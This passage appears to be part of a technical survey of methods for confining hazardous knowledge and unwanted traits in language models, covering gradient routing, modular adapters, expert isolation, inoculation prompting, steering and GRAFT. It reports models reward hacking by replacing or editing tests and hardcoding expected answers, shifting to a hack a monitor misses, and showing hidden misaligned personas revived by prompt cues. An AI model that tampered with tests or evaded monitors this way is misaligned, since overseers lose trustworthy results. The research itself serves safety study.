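| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
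| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and did much less damage to neighboring subjects than the strict filter. Still, a 38% penalty is large for a developer who wants a good medical model. The paper elsewhere puts the penalty on general topics at 6%, but that figure understates how far SGTM trails the filtered models. The compute saved by filtering was used to train on more general text, so the filtered models did better on those topics than the untreated model and are 15 to 20 percentage points ahead of SGTM.

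In the discussion of the original method, one commenter doubted that the penalty for using such techniques could ever fall below a factor of ten. Turner and colleagues replied that masking weights instead of activity would perform much better, and experiments with SGTM confirmed this at small scale. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology.

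A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users and release only the ablated one. The standard settings didn't allow this, because the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before ablation. So few weights could learn from biology text that the model never became good at the subject. A looser version used more forget weights and let biology text change some shared weights too. This lowered the penalty to 30% before ablation and still left it at 88% afterward, with little harm to other subjects.

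### GRAM and separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on giving different users access to different knowledge. A biosecurity laboratory, for example, might need a model that knows virology but not cyberattacks, while the public version should know neither. Filtering the training data would require a separate pretraining run for each version. The paper's method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), instead trains one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject.

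In each layer, a large core network works alongside several small modules. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. For virology text, training switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the core only some of the time. Setting that share is a compromise, because a core that learns from more virology text makes the complete model better at virology and the ablated model harder to strip of it. For general text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core works equally well with or without the modules.

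Roland and colleagues score models by *compute ratio*, a relative of the compute penalty. Let $s(\ell)$ be the number of training steps after which an untreated model first reached loss $\ell$ on some kind of text. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the treated model})}{s(\text{final loss of the untreated model})}$$

If an untreated model trained for 10,000 steps and a treated model is as good at virology as the untreated one was at step 6,000, the treated model's ratio is 0.6. A good result is a ratio near 1 on wanted subjects and a low ratio on removed ones. The ratio on removed subjects usually won't be close to zero, because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject. In a first test on children's stories, for example, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

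The main experiment trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or proprietary code. The core learned from half of the batches on these subjects. GRAM performed almost as well as filtering did on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five.

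The team then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of each removed subject. GRAM and filtering resisted relearning about equally well, while a model that had undergone maximum-entropy unlearning regained most of the knowledge it had lost. This was a mild attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

A simpler method matched GRAM when every document had a correct label. The team pretrained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a separate low-rank adapter, a common and very compact kind, on each subject. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject, so removal is, by construction, as good as filtering the subject out of the training text. However, each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text, and the team notes that such adapters may not have enough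 capacity for larger amounts.

With all four adapters switched on, performance fell on every subject, while the GRAM model was as good at virology with all its modules on as with the virology module alone. Four modules that can be combined freely give 16 versions of the model.

### Missing labels

The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. They treated the unlabeled text as general text for filtering and the adapters, but switched on and updated the core and every module when training GRAM on it. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either of the other methods. A ratio of 0.85 means that the filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an untreated model 85% of the way through training.

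Absorption would explain this result, since half of the sensitive text was unlabeled and the core could have learned from it. Roland and colleagues favor that explanation but have not tested it directly in GRAM.

The experiment removed labels at random, as did the experiments with forest stories and Spanish, but a real classifier makes systematic errors. It might recognize virology papers but miss forum posts about growing viruses. A module trained only on papers may be less helpful on forum posts and so absorb less from them. Egashira and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, systematic errors in accepting wrong answers did far more damage than random ones. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions in a post about GRAM. The Wikipedia experiment is the best evidence so far because its labels came from a real classifier, but nobody knows how much biology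 that classifier missed.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the amount of training text in proportion. At each size, they tested one version, which kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters both gave results close to filtering at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning restored less of the removed knowledge.

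Part of that second trend comes from the design of the attack, which always used half a million tokens, a shrinking share of the training data as models grow. The ratios are also relative to an untreated model of the same size, but an attacker cares about absolute ability, and larger models are still better at the removed subjects, as the team's post points out. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's result on virology was out of line with the others, which the team attributes to its settings.

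### A removable part for every source

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) sort text by its source instead of by whether it is dangerous. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, which they call sinks. An article's title determined which 100 sinks were active while the model processed it. There are enough combinations of sinks for every article to have its own set without making the model larger.

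This method doesn't block any gradients, so the shared neurons learn from every article, and updates from other articles keep disturbing any fact that only one article contains. The article's own sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and the shared neurons are then no longer pushed to learn it.

Switching off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article and left facts that other articles repeat, much as retraining without the article did. In both cases, the model still knew some facts found only in that article because it could infer them from other knowledge.

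In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues added the seven Harry Potter books to a sample of web text and gave them their own sinks. With these sinks turned off, the model learned about the books from fine-tuning on part of them at nearly the same pace as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books by negative preference optimization recovered its knowledge of them within 10 steps. The method is better suited to withdrawing a book at a publisher's request than to removing hazardous knowledge, which is spread over many sources. The developer also has to define the sources before training begins.

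### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

All of these methods have to start before the model learns the unwanted material. Turner and colleagues tried to make their three steps work as fine-tuning on a finished model and failed. One of them suspected that fine-tuning comes too late because the model has already formed its representations of concepts.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to isolate hazardous knowledge in models that have already been trained. They use *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small router in each layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the three models they used, the router picks eight of the 128 or 256 experts in each layer. Their method, REX, adds eight more experts to every layer and is meant to move the hazardous knowledge into them.

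The new experts begin as copies of the existing experts that hazardous text relies on most relative to general text. An expert that the router picks for 10% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones is a better candidate than one it picks for 30% of both. Jin and colleagues scale down the experts they copied, then continue training on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones, while general text can use and change only the old ones. The router learns from both kinds of text, and two additional losses train it to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

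With the new experts deleted, the models still scored 63% to 70% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 79% to 83% originally and 25% for guessing. The team therefore added a light RMU treatment, which lowered the scores to about 30%. Masking alone, the part of the method taken from SGTM, had left one model at 68%, compared with 64% for the full procedure before RMU. Masking keeps new knowledge out of the old experts but does little to remove the knowledge already in them, so the suspicion about late separation was largely right.

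REX's main advantage appeared in later training. A pretrained model has to learn to follow instructions before most people can use it, and nobody had tested whether the knowledge would stay confined during that step. Jin and colleagues reattached the deleted experts, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions with the life-science material removed, and deleted the experts again. The table gives biology scores before and after this fine-tuning. The last row shows the same cleaned model fine-tuned without reattaching the experts.

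| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| REX, experts not reattached | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

RMU's effect had almost disappeared in two of the three models. REX kept more than half of its reduction in every case, though Intern-S2 regained 25 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the router. While the experts are attached, the router sends them text related to the hazardous subject, so they receive most of the updates that would revive the knowledge. Removing the experts also removes those updates.

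The last row also shows the limits of this protection. A developer can reattach the deleted experts during its own fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. Fine-tuning the public model therefore resembles the last row, where ordinary instructions without any life science raised Qwen3.5's score by 31 points. Fine-tuning on biology papers would probably raise it more. REX helps a company keep the knowledge out of the model it releases, but offers much less protection after the release.

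It is not yet clear how a model pretrained with SGTM or GRAM would respond to the same treatment. Its retain weights should hold much less of the knowledge, because SGTM and GRAM models relearned it about as slowly as filtered models, which have little to revive. But instruction data has no labels for hazardous content, and later training could move knowledge from the modules into the core if both are active. Roland and colleagues say later training could either strengthen or weaken the separation.

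### Entangled knowledge and information in the prompt

Confinement relies on being able to separate the unwanted knowledge from the rest. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda, uses the term *entanglement* for cases where learning one capability is intrinsically tied to learning another. Its example is a small network trained to compress and redraw handwritten digits from 0 to 4, which also accurately encodes the digits from 5 to 9. All digits share curves and strokes, so no choice of training examples from 0 to 4 would keep the network from learning about 5 to 9.

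Virology and cell biology are related in a similar way. This partly explains the 38% compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment in the Wikipedia experiment. Even the weak filter, which kept all the articles on those subjects, had a 7% penalty. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a general exam from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop on that exam, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

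Turner and colleagues hope that routing can at least reduce how much useful knowledge is lost in making a model safer. To keep a model from working out how to make a biological weapon, a filter might have to remove so much general biology that the model would be useless in that field. Routing could in principle confine a narrower set of skills to a removable module and leave the general biology in place. But if the model can derive the dangerous part from general biology, deleting the module won't prevent it from doing so.

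Deletion also does not prevent a user from supplying the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM models can use these facts, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could. The risk grows as models get better at searching the web and reading long documents, so developers would still need to monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

### No production use yet

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Anthropic did the research with AE Studio, where most of the team works.

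Roland and colleagues expect that a production version of GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. The developer must also choose which subjects to isolate before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and would discover a poor choice only at the end. All of the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

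## Inoculation prompts and inoculation adapters

SGTM and GRAM reserve part of the network to learn unwanted material during training. *Inoculation* instead uses an outside source that already produces the bad trait. The source can be a sentence in the prompt, a vector added to the model's internal activity, or an adapter. The developer adds it while the model trains on data that shows the trait, then removes it before anyone uses the model. Because the source already produces the trait during training, there is less pressure on the model's lasting weights to learn it.

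### One training example

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses simple math problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. The training answer is correct but written in Spanish and in capital letters, beginning "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Suppose the developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.

As in corrective training, the push toward each token is proportional to $1-p$. The table uses invented values of $p$ and treats each word as one token.

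| Word | What it teaches | $p$ without a prompt | Push | $p$ with "You always speak in Spanish" | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATALIA | Capitals | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| VENDIÓ | Spanish | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the prompt, the push toward Spanish is about a twentieth as strong, while the push toward capitals is unchanged.

Tan and colleagues tracked answer probabilities in Qwen2.5-7B using questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. When they trained the model with the Spanish prompt and tested it without that prompt, the probability of capitalized English answers like "WATER" rose to almost 1, while that of Spanish answers like "Agua" soon stopped rising. The next table gives the share of longer answers with only one of the two traits when the test prompt asked for a helpful and concise assistant.

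| Prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral prompt usually showed both traits. The other two mostly learned a combination that never appeared in their training data. The traits separated less cleanly when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers. In that case, the model trained with the Spanish prompt used capitalized English only 35% of the time.

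The prompt works because of the behavior it produces in the model. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught the model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so the German had not spread. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection, and the model spoke German as Bob too.

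### Predicting which prompts will work

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, turn this idea into a rough formula. After training with the inoculation prompt, the trait changes under ordinary prompts by

$$\Delta T = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

$T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the trait in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the level the untrained model shows when it gets the inoculation prompt. The factor $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

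Suppose 90% of the training answers flatter the user, the untrained model flatters 5% of the time, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training would raise the model's flattery rate by 85 percentage points. If a prompt already makes the untrained model flatter 80% of the time, training with that prompt would raise the rate by only 10 points. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

The formula also applies to wanted traits, which explains one drawback of the method. When the team trained a model on playful, brief answers and inoculated against brevity, it learned almost as much playfulness as with ordinary training and almost no brevity. But when they trained it on empathetic, playful answers and inoculated against playfulness, it learned neither trait. Asking a model for playful answers also makes it more empathetic, so the prompt had already supplied both traits.

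Developers can therefore test prompts on the untrained model and choose one that brings out the bad trait strongly and the wanted one weakly. Across four experiments, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the bad behavior and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

### What inoculation prompts kept out

In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, every training answer was a reward hack that returned the exact value a visible test expected. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. All four prompts reduced hacking, and with two of them the model solved more problems correctly than before training. The hacks still contained valid Python, so the model could learn to write code from them.

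None of these prompts had made the untrained model hack, so the formula cannot explain why they worked. Part of the benefit may come simply from using different prompts in training and testing, though unrelated prompts did much worse.

Inoculation also reduced sycophancy, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, usually with little loss of the skill the training was meant to teach. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the effect. In preliminary experiments on two of the tasks, the protection also weakened with longer training.

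Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against emergent misalignment. Training with the single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented it on three datasets, including insecure code. Scores on two knowledge exams were no worse than after the same training without the prompt. But the models still wrote insecure code when tested without it, because what inoculation prevents depends on what the prompt describes, and this one described malice in general.

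### Use in Anthropic's production training

The reward hacking experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic included runs with an inoculation prompt, which told the model that hacking was acceptable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still learned to hack. The prompt alone is therefore not enough for a developer who also wants the model to stop tampering with tests.

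In reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits hacking can also lead the model to try more hacks. A variant called recontextualization avoids this by collecting the model's attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then replacing that prompt with one that encourages misbehavior when training on those attempts.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues state that Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting in production training of Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking, then fine-tuning a model on the edited episodes. This did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests.

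### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues introduced a version in 2025 that needs no prompt during training. It uses a *persona vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To find the vector for sycophancy, a developer collects answers under prompts that encourage flattery and prompts that discourage it, then subtracts the average activity of the second group from that of the first. *Preventative steering* adds this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

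$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity, $v$ is the vector and $c$ sets its strength. The developer stops adding the vector once training ends.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after fine-tuning with the strongest steering they tried.

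| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Steering prevented much of the sycophancy in Llama, less of the bad behavior in the other cases, and almost none of Llama's hallucination. Scores on a general exam varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. Each result comes from a single run, and the team tested strengths only up to 3. Riché and colleagues used 5, which worked better for them than 1.

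The vector also changed behavior it was not meant to affect. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this drop probably came from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had weakened. Steering Llama against sycophancy raised the rate from 8.2% to 11.9%.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt or vector can only bring out what a model is already able and willing to do. Riché and colleagues use an adapter instead, because training can put almost any trait into one. They first train an adapter on data that shows only the bad trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the real task data, which shows both the bad trait and a wanted one. Finally, they discard the first adapter. If $W$ is the original model's weights, the model uses

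$$W + \Delta_{\text{bad}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} \text{ in training, and } W + \Delta_{\text{task}} \text{ afterward}$$

Only $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ changes during the second stage.

In one experiment, the task data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The team wanted the model to learn French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with malicious answers, which had nothing to do with sports. The final model retained about as much French as a model trained with an inoculation prompt, and it was less misaligned. In general, unrelated data like this worked about as well as data matched to the task.

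Inoculation adapters had the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts when the unwanted skill was one the model didn't already have. The team trained a model with 70 billion weights on French text in a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. Describing the cipher in a prompt did not enable the model to use it, so an inoculation prompt failed to keep the skill out. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training text contained no plain French. Adapters also kept out hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to write when a prompt asks for it.

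Two variants add *gates*, small trainable functions that output a value $g$ between 0 and 1 for each part of the bad adapter at each token. In the gated version, $g$ scales the bad adapter down where it is less useful. The complementary version also scales the task adapter by $1-g$, so the task adapter contributes less wherever the bad one contributes more.

Across nine experiments, the plain adapter suppressed the bad trait the most, but it also lost more of the wanted trait than prompts or steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed more of the bad one. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the bad one about as well as steering. These are averages with wide margins of error, and the ranking varied between experiments.

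Two controls support the explanation. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect. A frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait weakened both the bad and the wanted traits somewhat, but was much worse than the inoculation adapter at keeping out the bad one.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues argue that inoculation prompting often makes misbehavior depend on a cue. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out substantial misalignment, though it had no such effect on the original model. The misalignment rate reached 31% across the prompts they tried.

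Another experiment trained a model on 90 questions whose answers matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when questions used the same unusual format as the 90. The team then inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven took on the Hitler persona in at most 1% of answers when tested without the prompt, but one still adopted it.

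With the prompt, the rate in the nine successful models was close to 100%, far higher than without any inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. But when the team used different wording for the inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back, so the range of triggers is hard to predict.

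*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes inoculation prompts built around an invented token, which do not solve the problem either. On questions similar to the training data, a cue about quarantine raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and a cue about simulation raised it to 0.43.

### Partial remedies

Anthropic's production training differs from these experiments in two ways that might help. The model learns from its own attempts, and those attempts include written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by fine-tuning models on wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompts asked for wrong answers to trivia and normal behavior otherwise. The table shows misaligned answers to open questions when the test included the same prompt.

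| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from causing misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. A model gives its own answers a higher probability under the inoculation prompt, so it probably has less to learn from them.

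The reasoning text itself accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1%, since most of the drop occurred even when the team deleted the reasoning before training. The experiments used fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their tests without the inoculation prompt, so their 75–90% reduction doesn't rule out misbehavior that depends on that prompt.

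Another remedy uses a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the bad one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) had data in which 5% of the examples were clean. They repeated the clean examples to make up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, the bad trait appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average the models retained more of the wanted trait.

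The developer has to choose the clean examples carefully, because mistaking a bad example for a clean one brought back much more of the trait than inoculating a clean example by mistake. The model still showed the trait when asked to. Replacing half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced this by about half.

### Whether adapters leave a trigger

Removing an inoculation adapter also removes the cue that was present during training. Riché and colleagues tested this in three experiments where inoculation prompts had left unexpected triggers. They tried prompts that negated the original instruction, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. The plain adapter left no new triggers. The gated version left a few weak triggers in one experiment. The complementary version left clear triggers in two experiments, though weaker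 than those left by inoculation prompts.

In two of the three experiments, the team also had another AI model search for prompts that caused harm. The worst prompts it found did not make models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because a search can miss a trigger.

### How close inoculation comes to confinement

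When a model is trained with an inoculation prompt, whatever it learns of the trait goes into the same weights as everything else, and at best becomes tied to the prompt. Deleting the prompt hides that learning without removing it, which is why Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning. Inoculation prompting is closer to suppression than to isolation.

A steering vector is separate from the weights, but it can only steer the model toward something it can already do. It also stays fixed during training, so it can't encode anything new from the data. Any part of the trait the vector doesn't supply can still enter the weights, as much of the sycophancy and hallucination did in Tang and colleagues' tests.

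An inoculation adapter comes closest to confinement because it stores the trait in weights that the developer can delete. But the adapter is frozen, while the removable parts in SGTM and GRAM keep learning from unwanted data. It therefore holds only what the developer taught it beforehand, and the task adapter can still learn the rest.

Riché and colleagues report no relearning test, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way resists further training on the bad trait better than one never trained on it. The developer also has to know the trait in advance and collect examples of it. If a coding model discovers a new way to cheat during reinforcement learning, a frozen adapter trained on older hacks may not produce that cheat, and the task adapter would then learn it from the reward.

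## Confining reward hacking to a removable adapter

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), uses a removable adapter that keeps learning throughout reinforcement learning, unlike an inoculation adapter. Their experiments are the most direct comparison so far between isolating reward hacking and penalizing it, because both remedies used the same imperfect monitor on the same tasks.

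GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged so that the model has no incentive to evade the monitor, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The monitor's verdict only determines which weights an answer can change.

### Two adapters and an anchor task

GRAFT freezes the model's weights and adds two adapters of equal size, each made of extra neurons in every layer. The *retain adapter* is meant to hold the skills we want the model to keep, and the *forget adapter* is meant to hold the reward hacks. In the main experiment, the two adapters together were about 0.7% of the model's size. Training follows three rules.

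| Training answer | Adapters switched on | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Both |
| Main task, flagged | Both | Forget only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Retain only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Anchor training serves the same purpose as SGTM's rule for retain text. It trains the model without the adapter that will later be removed, ideally on a similar task that has no loophole.

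Ward and colleagues double the updates from flagged answers because those answers change only half of the trainable weights. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would be acting as a mild penalty after all. They also change how GRPO calculates advantages, by leaving flagged answers out of the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_j : j \text{ not flagged})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

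Flagged answers tend to have high rewards. If they counted toward the average reward, most of the answers that update the retain adapter would have negative advantages, and the released model would be less stable.

Hacking separated less cleanly when the team used low-rank adapters, a common type, instead of extra neurons. Two low-rank adapters add to the same weight matrix, which becomes $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If each $\Delta$ could be any matrix, both would get the same gradient, so every unflagged answer would change the two adapters identically. Adapters made of extra neurons have their own input and output weights, so the two can develop differently.

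### The banana question

In one of the smaller experiments, a model answers simple questions about objects, such as the color of a banana. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. On questions about color, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1, up to 0.3. The hack is using these words to get the bonus. The monitor flags the last three words but misses "indeed" when it appears without the others.

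Suppose the model gives the four answers below. The penalty in this task was 10 points.

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage in GRAFT | Adapters updated in GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | +0.99 | −0.12 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | −0.90 | +0.12 | Forget |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | +1.01 | +0.12 | Both |
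| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | −1.09 | −2.26 | Forget |

At first, the penalty mainly discourages "actually" and hardly distinguishes the plain answer from the one with "indeed". Once the flagged words disappear, the bonus of 0.1 is the only difference. In a group of two plain answers and two with "indeed", the plain answers get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Training now pushes toward "indeed" about as strongly as it pushed away from "actually" earlier. In the experiment, the penalized model ended up using "indeed" consistently.

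In GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" earn the same bonus, so the model gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses. Answers with "actually" change only the forget adapter. An answer with "indeed" alone still changes both adapters, and the table shows a small push in the wrong direction. But combining words earns a larger bonus, and the monitor flags "indeed" when it appears with any of the other three words, so those answers change only the forget adapter.

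### Results on arithmetic puzzles

The main experiment used the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B in an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It returns a solution file and a test file, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check on which numbers it used, or by changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else.

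Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on another model's solutions, a small share of which cheated. After this step, Qwen3-8B hacked in 4.7% of its answers. Khalifa and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% cheating examples was enough to make several models learn to hack in later reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, only two of the eight models they tried did so. The anchor task was a set of ordinary programming problems.

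Without any remedy, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. Training collapsed in two of three runs, and the average honest solve rate fell far below that of the starting model. With a penalty, the model switched from replacing tests to deleting a number check, which it did in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the flagged hacks and the reward would have rated a penalized model the best of the alternatives to GRAFT, even though it hacked in 28% of its answers.

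The GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version of the environment without the files, where it could not cheat. However, one of the paper's tables gives solve rates of 60.2% and 79.2%, a gain of 19 points.

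A control experiment shows that the routing was necessary. Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters but let every puzzle answer update both, then deleted one. The resulting model solved as many puzzles as the GRAFT model but hacked in about 22% of its answers. Training on the anchor task alone did not teach the model to hack but improved puzzle solving only slightly, so most of GRAFT's gain came from practice on the puzzles.

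Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both gave lower solve rates than GRAFT. The comparison with inoculation prompting is less secure than the one with penalties, because the team tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, penalties and steering but ran inoculation prompting at the rate chosen for training without a remedy. In a second version of the environment, half of the prompts told the model that the test was read-only, and tampering earned nothing on those prompts. There, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and solving, and all the methods had similar solve rates. The model could keep learning to solve puzzles on the read-only prompts even if it always cheated on the others.

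The monitor's blind spot was also a design choice, since a program in this environment can catch every hack by comparing the returned files with the originals. When Khalifa and colleagues used an equally complete detector to penalize hacking by Qwen2.5-7B, hacking fell below 20% while honest solving kept improving. The 26% in GRAFT's comparison therefore shows what happens when a monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, and a developer with a better monitor might not need GRAFT. Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the cheating examples from the initial fine-tuning data, without using a penalty or GRAFT. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

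### Hacking on other coding tasks

Ward and colleagues also tested whether the forget adapter had learned to cheat in general or only on these puzzles. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, and again let the model edit the tests.

| Model | Hacks on HumanEval | Hacks on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7% | 39.6% |
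| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly wrote the visible test's expected answers directly into its code. It could not have learned this from the puzzles, where that shortcut doesn't exist, so the removable adapter must have learned something broader than how to replace a test. Deleting that adapter removed the new cheating as well.

Penalized models used this trick in 28.8% of their LeetCode answers, compared with 8.8% for the starting model and 7.6% for GRAFT after deletion. The penalty stopped the one hack the monitor could detect, but it left a tendency to cheat that carried over to other problems.

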